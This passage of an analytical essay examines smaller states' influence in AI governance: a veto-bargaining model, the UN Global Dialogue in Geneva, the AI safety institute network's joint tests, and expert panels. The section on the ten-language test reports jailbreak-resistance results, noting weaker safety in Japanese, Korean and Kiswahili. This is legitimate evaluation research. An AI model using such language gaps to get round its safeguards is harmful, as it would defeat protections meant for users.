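Now suppose that both states resent having been left out of the drafting, and *c* is 1. The smaller state needs at least 3 and the developer state at least 6. To get the smaller state's signature, the setter has to give up a point or reduce the resentment, for instance by asking for comments on an early draft. If the smaller state's neighbours then join and its loss from staying out rises to 7, it signs at 2 again, even though it is as resentful as before.

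| Case | Lowest programme the smaller state signs | Lowest programme the developer state signs |
|---|---|---|
| No cost of exclusion | 2 | 5 |
| Cost of exclusion of 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of exclusion of 1, and the smaller state's loss from staying out rises to 7 | 2 | 6 |

Exclusion makes a state refuse only when *c* is larger than the margin by which it would otherwise have signed. The smaller state in the first row has no margin at 2, so any resentment would make it refuse. At 5 it has a margin of 3, so it would refuse only if its resentment were greater than 3.

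### If the smaller states refuse together

So far each state's *r* has been a fixed number, but if Gruber is right, it depends on what the other states do. Suppose there are 40 smaller states, all with an ideal of 8 and no cost of exclusion. A state's loss from staying out is 2 if none of the other 39 signs, and it rises linearly with the share that sign, reaching 6 if they all do.

When the setter proposes 2, there are two stable outcomes, one where every government signs and one where none does, because in either case no single government would do better by changing its decision. A government that expects all the others to sign will sign too. If it expects none of them to sign, it would lose only 2 by staying out, so it refuses anything below 6. When they all sign, each ends up 6 points from its ideal, whereas each would have lost only 2 if they had all refused. All 40 governments therefore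 sign voluntarily and are still worse off than if there had been no programme, as Gruber argues can happen.

Refusing together also changes the setter's calculation. Say each smaller state's signature is worth 0.15 points to the setter. The setter would not move a whole point for one signature, but all 40 are worth 6 points, more than the 4 it would give up by moving from 2 to 6. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* gives some support to the idea that these signatures have value. It argues that powerful states grant safeguards such as veto rights because cooperation tends to be less effective and less legitimate without weaker states' willing participation.

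The setter can give up less than it would by moving to 6. At 4, a state signs once half of the others have, so the setter could offer the first 20 or so governments funding or computing time, and the rest would then sign without an offer. Romer and Rosenthal saw that groups who want less than the setter have an incentive to combine against it, and warned that forming such coalitions may be very difficult. For smaller states, part of the difficulty is that each has to trust the others not to take the first good offer.

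### What the model predicts

The model predicts that states with poor outside options will accept programmes far from what they want, while states with good ones will hold out for a concession or stay away. Exclusion by itself doesn't predict refusal or withdrawal, and among equally resentful states, those that leave should mostly be the ones with good outside options. Evidence on exclusion and trust is needed to judge whether *c* is large enough to matter. The record of exits from international organisations is a better test of the rest of the model than an invented example.

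The AI summits only partly fit the model. The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris, as states with good outside options might. But most African governments did not sign in New Delhi, and few of them have good alternatives. A declaration without money or obligations leaves *r* close to zero for everyone, so even a slight drawback or disagreement can prevent a signature. The model should work better for agreements that control something scarce, such as chips, money or test results. It also assumes that a state has received an offer, so it doesn't cover governments that were not invited, such as Nigeria's at Évian.

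The model also implies that signatures do not prove consent. A state with an ideal of 2 and nothing to lose by staying out signs at 2, and so does a state with an ideal of 8 that would lose 6 by staying out. On a list of signatories they look the same. The list would not show resentment either, because a state with *c* = 1 and *r* = 7 behaves like one with *c* = 0 and *r* = 6. Better evidence would come from what a government asked for before it saw the draft, the amendments it proposed, or whether it kept signing once it had an alternative. But a signature does not prove reluctance, and the three Central American latecomers to Pax Silica may simply have liked its declaration.

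### What the model leaves out

Real negotiations cover several issues at once. A state that cares mostly about language data and little about model testing can give way on testing in return for a paragraph on languages, and both sides may gain. Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left out such trades. A single scale also can't show cases where access and safety don't compete, as when a country learns both to test and to use models in the same training programme.

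The two-state illustration has no side payments either. A setter could leave the programme at 2 and offer a reluctant government a data centre or a trade concession, which it may well prefer to rewriting the text for everyone. The model also treats each state as a single person with one ideal. In practice, a government may sign to strengthen its position at home. Mexico's leaders, for example, wanted NAFTA partly to make their market reforms harder to reverse. A foreign ministry and a parliament could also disagree considerably about what their country would lose by staying out.

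Everyone in the original model also knows everyone else's preferences and what a proposal would do. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* relaxes this assumption by allowing for a responder that may be unable to evaluate the proposed policies, like a small ministry reading a text on frontier AI. The setter can also try to persuade the responder. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, found that a setter does best either by revealing nothing or by running a simple test with two possible results, and that it reveals partial information when it expects enough disagreement. Britain's discussion paper before Bletchley could have worked this way, by moving other governments' preferred policies towards Britain's, although it may only have informed them.

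A setter may lose control of a forum, and its concessions may not last. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild et al., 2024) traces how the United States helped to build an inclusive World Trade Organization, then came to contest it and to prefer more exclusive alternatives. After smaller states win a better text in one forum, the setter may move its business to another. Other states can also compete for the setter's role. Romer and Rosenthal asked whether such competition would bring outcomes back to the median or leave the setter with some of its power, but left the question open.

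Repeated meetings could help smaller states or hurt them. After a refusal, the setter may come back with a better offer, so a state that expects this has a reason to refuse the first one. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) notes that theorists have given this situation only limited attention. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) considered how a setter might exploit a sequence of elections. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), one setter makes every proposal and can reopen what voters have already approved. The last two rounds leave at most one voter with any gain, so voters have little reason to trust a generous offer made earlier.

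The other participants' prospects are better when the agenda changes. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) compares repeating the same proposal forever with alternating between proposals that favour each party in turn. Repeating one proposal gives no party a new reason to refrain from vetoing it. When proposals alternate, parties that care enough about the future may accept a bad round for the sake of later good ones. The AI summits change hosts, but that gives a smaller state a reason to be patient only if it expects a later agenda to suit it.

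## Equal seats at the United Nations, and what limits their use

A smaller state can attend an AI summit only if the host invites it, and must then wait for the host's draft. Every UN member may attend the UN Dialogue, where two ambassadors, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics. If smaller states lacked influence only because they weren't invited, the Dialogue should largely have solved the problem.

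### How the Dialogue came about

The advisory body that had counted 118 countries outside seven prominent AI initiatives recommended a policy dialogue at the UN in its 2024 report. That September, governments committed to one in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They left the details to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led. According to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), member states were consulted on 17 January and 19 February 2025. The draft that followed went through at least four revisions. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August.

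The resolution gives the Dialogue seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

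The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. For each meeting, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who pick the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) pointed out before the first meeting that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body.

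A few words changed in drafting can settle an agenda a year in advance. In the third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a clause described the resolution itself as focusing on the non-military domain. The fourth revision, dated 17 July 2025, extended this limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final version kept those words. The co-chairs therefore could not have given autonomous weapons a session in Geneva, however many governments wanted one.

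A chair's revised draft doesn't normally name the government behind a change, so it is hard to tell who wanted this one. The change may have been a sensible division of labour, because governments already discuss autonomous weapons under a separate UN convention. But Costa Rica, which co-led the talks, had hosted a regional conference in 2023 that called for a treaty on such weapons. Leading a negotiation evidently doesn't guarantee that a state's concerns end up in the result.

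### Who chose the themes

The first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) see their appointment as an effort to move away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. That description fits El Salvador better than Estonia, which, as an EU member, could already comment on summit drafts through Brussels.

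López and Tammsaar consulted governments and others for about six months and merged the seven topics into four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, bridging AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The United Nations put open-source AI, which had its own line in the resolution, under the theme of AI divides. Safety, the first topic in the resolution, came third in Geneva. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that López and Tammsaar also invited governments and other participants to volunteer to lead the thematic sessions. Each session had one government and one non-governmental co-chair.

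Aneja and Gupta object to the order of the themes, which puts opportunities and access before safety and rights. They argue that this order assumes more access to AI is good in itself and draws attention away from the companies that profit. If the order reflects anyone's priorities, they are probably the governments', because it is closer to their ranking, which emphasizes capacity-building, than to that of most other groups. This is despite civil society sending in more written submissions than any other group. The order of four headings is weak evidence, however. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting where participants asked for more openness about how the co-chairs decide the agenda and use the submissions.

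### A summary instead of a negotiated text

In a UN negotiation, governments go through a draft and propose changes until nobody objects or somebody calls a vote. A determined government can hold up a sentence for weeks. But once a government has accepted the wording, others can quote it to that government at later meetings. Small delegations depend on such agreed language because they can't reopen every argument each year.

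A co-chairs' summary is the two chairs' own account of what they heard. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue calls this a deliberate design that lets every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. That claim has some merit, because powerful states could not strike out paragraphs in Geneva and small delegations did not have to stay up all night defending them. But no government has accepted the summary, so a smaller state can't hold anyone to it.

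The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI is promising for development if countries build capacity and do not merely gain access.
- Persistent divides in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and access to technology are essential.
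- Human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for governments to meet.

The summary covers human rights, capacity-building and AI's linguistic implications, all of which were dropped from the declaration that governments had signed in New Delhi five months earlier. The most likely reason is that India needed many governments to sign, while López and Tammsaar needed only to agree with each other. Smaller states may often have to choose between a text that includes their concerns and one that large states have signed.

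### The meeting, and the figure of 111

By the UN's count, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including six heads of state and government and more than 60 ministers. Nearly twice as many countries took part as had signed in New Delhi. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, while the UN reports over 3,000 participants. The figures may differ because some counts include people who registered but never came. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, the UN's record of António Guterres's opening speech, has him speaking of 193 nations stepping through the door together, but at least 30 of them were absent by the UN's count. Aneja and Gupta place the United States outside the meeting or at its edge.

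At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, gives no basis for the figure, and as worded it can't be right. Eighty-nine countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, which leaves about 104 UN members that did not, or 107 if the three that joined after the summit are left out, still fewer than 111. Participants from around 170 countries had also attended an ITU meeting on AI governance in July 2025, according to Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, although many did not represent governments.

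The nearest published figure is the advisory body's 118, which *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (World Economic Forum, 2025) repeated a year later. UN officials may have compared the attendance list with those 118 countries and found 111 of them on it. But then only 52 of the other 75 UN members can have come. Almost all of the 118 would have attended, while nearly a third of the 75 better-connected states, which include the whole EU, stayed away. That seems unlikely, so Guterres may have misremembered the 118 or used a different list. Still, many of the governments in Geneva had probably never helped to write an AI text outside the UN.

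### What smaller states obtained

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) lists the requests it took to Geneva. Because the South Centre speaks for developing countries in general, its list is a fair standard for judging the results.

| Request | Position after the Dialogue |
|---|---|
| Finance for AI infrastructure, including a Global Fund on AI | Guterres promised recommendations; the fund was still a proposal in November |
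| Partnerships for capacity-building | A UN-supported network of centres |
| Compulsory knowledge sharing and technology transfer | The summary calls access to technology essential, but obliges nobody to provide it |
| Support for open-source AI | Part of one theme, but not among the areas of convergence |
| Control over national data used to train AI | Not among the areas of convergence |
| A substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods | A general call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" |

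The network is the most tangible result. More than 20 governments had nominated centres by July, and by late November the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Its members are to share knowledge and widen access to training. The UN also set up an online Partnerships Hub, which listed more than 350 commitments and initiatives. López described many of these as already under way, so the total is a poor measure of new help.

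Small ministries also find it hard to navigate the help that already exists. A UNESCO official told the second day's plenary, in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, that UN bodies were running 623 capacity-building initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one body. Most were software tools and research, with much less training. At the same session, the UN presented an improved version of a single catalogue of these initiatives, a modest but useful aid for a government with two or three AI officials.

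Smaller states obtained a promise of a fund, but no commitment on its size. Guterres told the opening session that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison. A few hours later, at the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026), a Swiss journalist asked Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, how large the fund would be. She expected it to exist before the next Dialogue but could give no figure, and added that money was "hardly the challenge".

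At the General Assembly in September, developing states were still asking for a larger role in AI rules (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026), which suggests they did not consider the matter settled in Geneva.

### What a small delegation can do with its seat

The ITU's press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) promised every government an equal seat and developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes". The timetable made this difficult. The two plenary sessions for government statements were due to last three and a half hours in total, which would have given each of the 163 delegations less than 80 seconds if all had spoken.

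The thematic sessions allowed more discussion, but they overlapped. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the sessions on AI opportunities and AI divides at the same hour on the first afternoon. These were probably the two that mattered most to poorer countries, and a government with one AI expert in Geneva had to choose between them. There were also 59 side events. The overlap was small by UN standards, since no more than two thematic sessions ran at once. When the General Assembly's six main committees meet each autumn, a mission with three diplomats can cover at most half of them at the same time.

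Getting to the meeting costs money too. The resolution leaves travel support to voluntary contributions. For Geneva, the UN lists four contributors that supported selected participants from developing countries: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. The 2027 meeting in New York should be easier for governments, because nearly every UN member has a mission there, while some of the smallest have none in Geneva. But an expert who flies in from the capital will usually need an American visa. The United States must by treaty admit governments' delegates to UN meetings, though it has refused some. Campaigners and academics have much weaker protection.

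A seat is also less useful to a government that has nobody to prepare for the meeting. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at the Barbados summit that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. There are roughly two dozen low-income countries, so most of them can't have a team. A government without one has little evidence of its own about how AI systems fail and must argue from other people's. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired one of the Geneva sessions, made a similar point when she said that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", according to the United Nations.

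#### Studies of small delegations

In *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013), the political scientist Diana Panke used interviews with diplomats and statistical analysis to study how actively states negotiate in the General Assembly, where each member has one vote. She found that some states took part in most negotiations while others were mostly silent, and that states with small missions and thinly staffed ministries tended to be less active. Part of the reason is that diplomats have no position to defend when their ministries at home have sent no instructions.

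In *Absenteeism in the General Assembly of the United Nations* (2014), Panke found that poorer states and those with few staff missed more votes, even though voting takes far less effort than negotiating. She acknowledges that some absences are a choice, since a government with no stake in a resolution has little reason to attend. In her work on small states, she also found that they can make up some of the disadvantage by concentrating on a few subjects and sharing work within regional groups. Her findings make it likely that many of the 163 delegations in Geneva said little, and suggest that additional staff would help such governments more than another invitation.

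#### Consensus in world trade

Consensus can also conceal differences in power, and more staff would not change that. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines how governments bargained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Members of both have taken nearly all important decisions by consensus, so in theory even the smallest could block any of them.

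Steinberg compared how trade rounds, the long negotiations that produce new trade agreements, begin and end. Governments mostly launched rounds by following the rules. Weaker countries could refuse to start, so the opening mandates were broad and had something for everyone. The binding commitments came at the end, when market size counted for more. Proposals typically took shape in Washington and Brussels and passed through meetings of selected countries before the full membership saw them. Steinberg called the result "invisible weighting" because each country's consent still formally counted the same.

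The end of the Uruguay Round in 1994 is his clearest case. The United States and the European Community used what Gruber calls go-it-alone power when they joined the new World Trade Organization and withdrew from the original GATT agreement, which ended their obligations to any country that did not join the WTO. A developing country that disliked the new rules on patents or services could refuse them, but only by giving up its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

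Steinberg also explains why powerful states kept a rule that appears to favour weak ones. In open meetings, they learn what other countries want and will accept, which helps them draft a package that can pass. Submissions to a UN consultation could serve the same purpose, although the two ambassadors who read the submissions in Geneva had little power of their own.

Geneva produced no bargaining of this kind because there was no text to bargain over. The UN does have smaller groups, though. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in the same week the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission with about 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped to unveil it, so smaller states are not entirely excluded. The commission aims to widen access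 and build trust, and it does not write rules. But governments with a leader on it can talk regularly to those executives, which most of the 163 delegations can't do.

### Can smaller states win in a universal forum?

Defenders of universal forums reply that small states have won there on some issues, and would have had little chance to in a club. Small states make up most of the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over a large state's objection. In 2023 Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, led the campaign that persuaded the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states owe each other on climate change. Where decisions require consensus, small states also have some power if they act together. At the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle in 1999, African, Caribbean and Latin American ministers objected to the closed drafting sessions and threatened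 to withhold their consent. The meeting collapsed, although quarrels between the United States and Europe also contributed.

The Geneva meeting supports this reply with respect to the agenda. Two smaller states ran it, another had co-led the talks that created it, and capacity-building was a separate theme. Resolution 79/325 is perhaps the better example of a win, because governments negotiated it. It mentions high-performance computing for developing countries, and no member blocked it.

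The results are much weaker evidence, because nobody had to make concessions in Geneva. The meeting therefore couldn't show whether smaller states can obtain something that requires a developer state to give up money or freedom of action. On Steinberg's account, a good mandate would come at this stage and the harder bargaining later. Aneja and Gupta doubt that the later stage will come at all, since the UN lacks the authority to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments. When asked in Geneva how the UN could offer the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table", Baerbock said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". At the press stakeout, she had suggested that groups of countries from several regions could move first without waiting for all the others.

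Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also argues that smaller coalitions working within the UN process hold the most promise. It argues that the Dialogue has no prospect of constraining the United States or China, but that other countries could agree on technical matters. Costa Rica proposed something of this sort in Geneva: by 2027, willing countries would share terminology, comparable risk categories, incident reports and methods for testing AI in several languages. This would cost little and would help the governments with the fewest experts, which could use other countries' test results without first translating between systems.

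The second Dialogue, set for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, will be a harder test because governments will have wording to bargain over. The resolution requires the co-chairs to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, and South Korea, which was one of the ten countries in the inner group at Bletchley and Seoul. Whatever is agreed will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where governments may also decide whether the Dialogue continues.

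## Who takes part in technical work on AI safety

When governments discuss at a summit or at the UN whether AI models are safe, they mostly rely on tests that technical staff have already designed. Those staff chose which dangers to measure, which languages to test in, and what a model must do to pass. A government that had no part in these choices may find that nobody has measured the risk it wants to discuss.

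Whether a model's answer passes a test can depend on the marking criteria. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user has a lock of another man's hair and asks whether it will do for a DNA test. The model explains what kind of sample would work, mentions legal and ethical considerations, and recommends asking a professional. A second AI model, used to mark answers automatically, accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning. The human marker rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the user.

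*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between setting the rules of a test, such as the list of harms and the scoring, and contributing questions or translations to a test that others designed. It also examines who controls the computers and access to the models, because a team that borrows these can lose them.

### The safety institute network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists founders from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. These are almost the same members as the inner group from Bletchley and Seoul, except that Germany and Italy have no separate seats and Kenya has joined. Kenya is still the only African member, and no member is from Latin America.

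China, India and Brazil are outside the network. China's absence leaves a large gap in expertise, since companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). China has its own institutes, including one in Beijing headed by Yi Zeng, and has put its diplomatic effort into other bodies. The World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led lists the network among American initiatives.

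In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had already done. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of testing. Britain became the network's coordinator.

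The members also agreed on some principles in San Diego. One, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. In 2026 the network met again in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, for outside organisations that test AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its subjects as choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and running tests and recording the results. Language is not on that list, although the advice on comparability may touch on it. The members' next priority is AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

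### Who did what in the joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in early 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did in each exercise. In all three, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

Singapore helped lead the pilot and the test of agents, and it led the language test alone. It ran that test in all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for the human markers and led the analysis. Singapore has about six million people, so a state with a small population can set a technical agenda if it has the money and engineers.

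Kenya's role grew from one exercise to the next. In the language test, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. For the test of agents, they built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute, apart from the lead institutes, contributed new tasks. But a lead institute ran the Kenyan tasks, and the scoring followed the lead institutes' framework. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

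They found no record of Canada running one either, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to run one. Canada, however, can draw on rich universities and AI laboratories. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, according to public records, no computing power of its own.

There is also a technical reason for one institute to run all the tests, since results from different set-ups may not be comparable. Japan and Australia reran parts of the language test partly to check this. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that France and South Korea ran their own variations on the test of agents while Singapore ran the main one. Kenya could have done the same in Kiswahili without spoiling the comparison.

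### Ten languages

The language test used two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The questions covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The full English set had about 700 questions, and the institutes translated as many as they could, for more than 6,000 in total. Human markers then decided whether each answer was acceptable.

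On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of those in English, and mostly a little worse. But on jailbreaking, only about half of at least one model's answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. On privacy, English did worse than the other languages. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative because they rest on one run per language and few markers, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

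The institutes tested in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They wanted some languages with plenty of digital text and some with little, but they also needed fluent speakers on their staff. The tests did not cover Spanish, Arabic, Hindi or Portuguese. Kiswahili was probably included because Kenya is a member. Tanzania, which is not a member, also gets some of the benefit.

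The questions came from existing collections, mostly in English, with 48 from Japan. So one Telugu question asked whether a man in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika, and the model replied in a mixture of Telugu and English with a story about the actress Reese Witherspoon. The answer shows that the model is poor at Telugu, but it shows very little about the harms that Telugu speakers are likely to face. The UN panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A translated question from California or Tokyo is unlikely to cover such a scam. Kenya's fraud tasks in the later exercise were a step towards filling this gap.

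#### Automatic marking

Human markers are slow and expensive, so evaluators would like to use AI models instead. In the language test, the automatic marker disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages, including Kiswahili. In the agent test, automatic marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

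Adan and colleagues point out that in the test of agents, the scoring tools worked worst in the languages of those with least control over the tools, though they don't claim a causal link. The language test only partly supports this pattern, since Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement and Kiswahili one of the lowest. Scoring an agent's work over many steps may require a better command of the language than scoring a single answer. A government can't assume that an automatic scoring tool works in its language until speakers of the language have checked it.

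### Depending on other people's results

Suppose the health ministry in Tanzania is considering a chatbot that answers patients in Kiswahili. The network's test showed that one of two models was much less safe in Kiswahili than the other, but the ministry can't tell which one because the published results call them Model A and Model B. Developers have since released many new models, and the ministry has to wait for another institute to test those in Kiswahili or rely on what the developers say.

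It could run its own test, since the questions and the software are public. The computing need not cost much. Adan and colleagues, who also studied twelve African evaluation projects, describe a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda that used about 20 hours of processor time. Skilled staff and lasting access to models are harder to get. Several of the African teams tested commercial models on free credits that the companies could decline to renew. None of the benchmarking projects had documented access to a model before its release, so their results could at best influence the next version.

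In these twelve projects, African teams that designed their own tests but ran them on other people's infrastructure had at most partial independence. Only Sunbird and a South African project on sentiment in local languages had high independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The sample is also small, and it is unusual because the projects were chosen for their good documentation.

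A ministry could miss serious mistakes. The UN panel cites research on machine translation into and from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". An English-language safety test would not have revealed either error. The panel also finds that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

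### Two panels of experts

Two international bodies now summarise the published research for governments that can't test models themselves. The first, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley commissioned. The second is the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly created the panel in the same resolution as the UN Dialogue.

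| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate one adviser; more than 100 experts contribute | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| What they study | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
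| Who decides the text | The independent experts | The panel's members |

No government, including those of the United States and China, can edit either body's conclusions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that its experts had full discretion over the content, and the UN panel's members had the same freedom. On climate change, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's scientific panel line by line. A smaller state's main chance to influence either AI body therefore comes earlier, when it nominates people.

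The UN process gives more states that chance. The UN General Assembly asked for an open call and geographical balance, allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and barred UN employees. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The 40 appointed have 37 nationalities between them. Eight are from African states, including Burkina Faso, Uganda and Cabo Verde, and four are from Latin America and the Caribbean. China and the United States have two each. But nationality is an imperfect guide to experience. Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, for example, have made their academic careers in the United States.

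The UN panel also has a wider scope. Its first report, published in July 2026, covers farming, health care, jobs and child safety as well as dangerous capabilities, so it is closer to what most governments asked for before the Geneva meeting. But the panel reviews existing research and does not test models. It found that the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and its report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report. The panel's members, who come from 37 countries, can identify questions that nobody has studied, but they rely on others with laboratories to study them. The panel also depends on a few donors, and thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for support it could not have worked without.

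#### The vote on the UN panel

The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing its members. The appointments passed 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote, so the result is a better measure of opposition to the panel than of interest in it.

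The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reported that the United States also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The open call and published criteria weaken this complaint, but governments did have to accept or reject the Secretary-General's list as a whole, much like the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained on the full list of forty because it objected to one member, a Russian it accused of close links to state institutions.

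The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, regretted that there had been a vote. It had less reason for regret than it might seem, because the United States could have blocked the appointments under a strict consensus rule, whereas in the Assembly it could only record its objection. China also asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

### Standards committees

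Technical standards make some of these choices routine. The main international committee on AI standards, SC 42, belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members are national standards bodies, which each have one vote on texts that their experts have drafted. The standards are voluntary, but regulators and large customers often refer to them. Counting member countries would probably understate the imbalance, because employers usually pay for the experts' time, and large technology companies can spare more people than a small country's standards office. Okolo and Raji argue that the leading AI countries have a dominant voice in technical standards because of the strength of their companies and research institutions.

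Testing standards can put poorer countries at a disadvantage. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, such as enough access, time and computing power. Adan and colleagues checked the eight projects in their sample that had an African evaluator against these conditions and found that none documented meeting all of them. They acknowledge that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. If regulators began to require these conditions, a well-funded institute could buy what it lacked, but most African teams could not.

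### The argument for a small group

Some experts think that technical work should stay with a few countries. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) recommend that a core group deal with the most advanced AI. Countries would qualify for it through criteria such as AI capabilities, regulation, home-grown developers or concentrations of expert talent. Other countries would join a second track on AI in the public interest. They warn that a wider scope would bring in many more companies and draw the talks into other disputes, such as those over social media.

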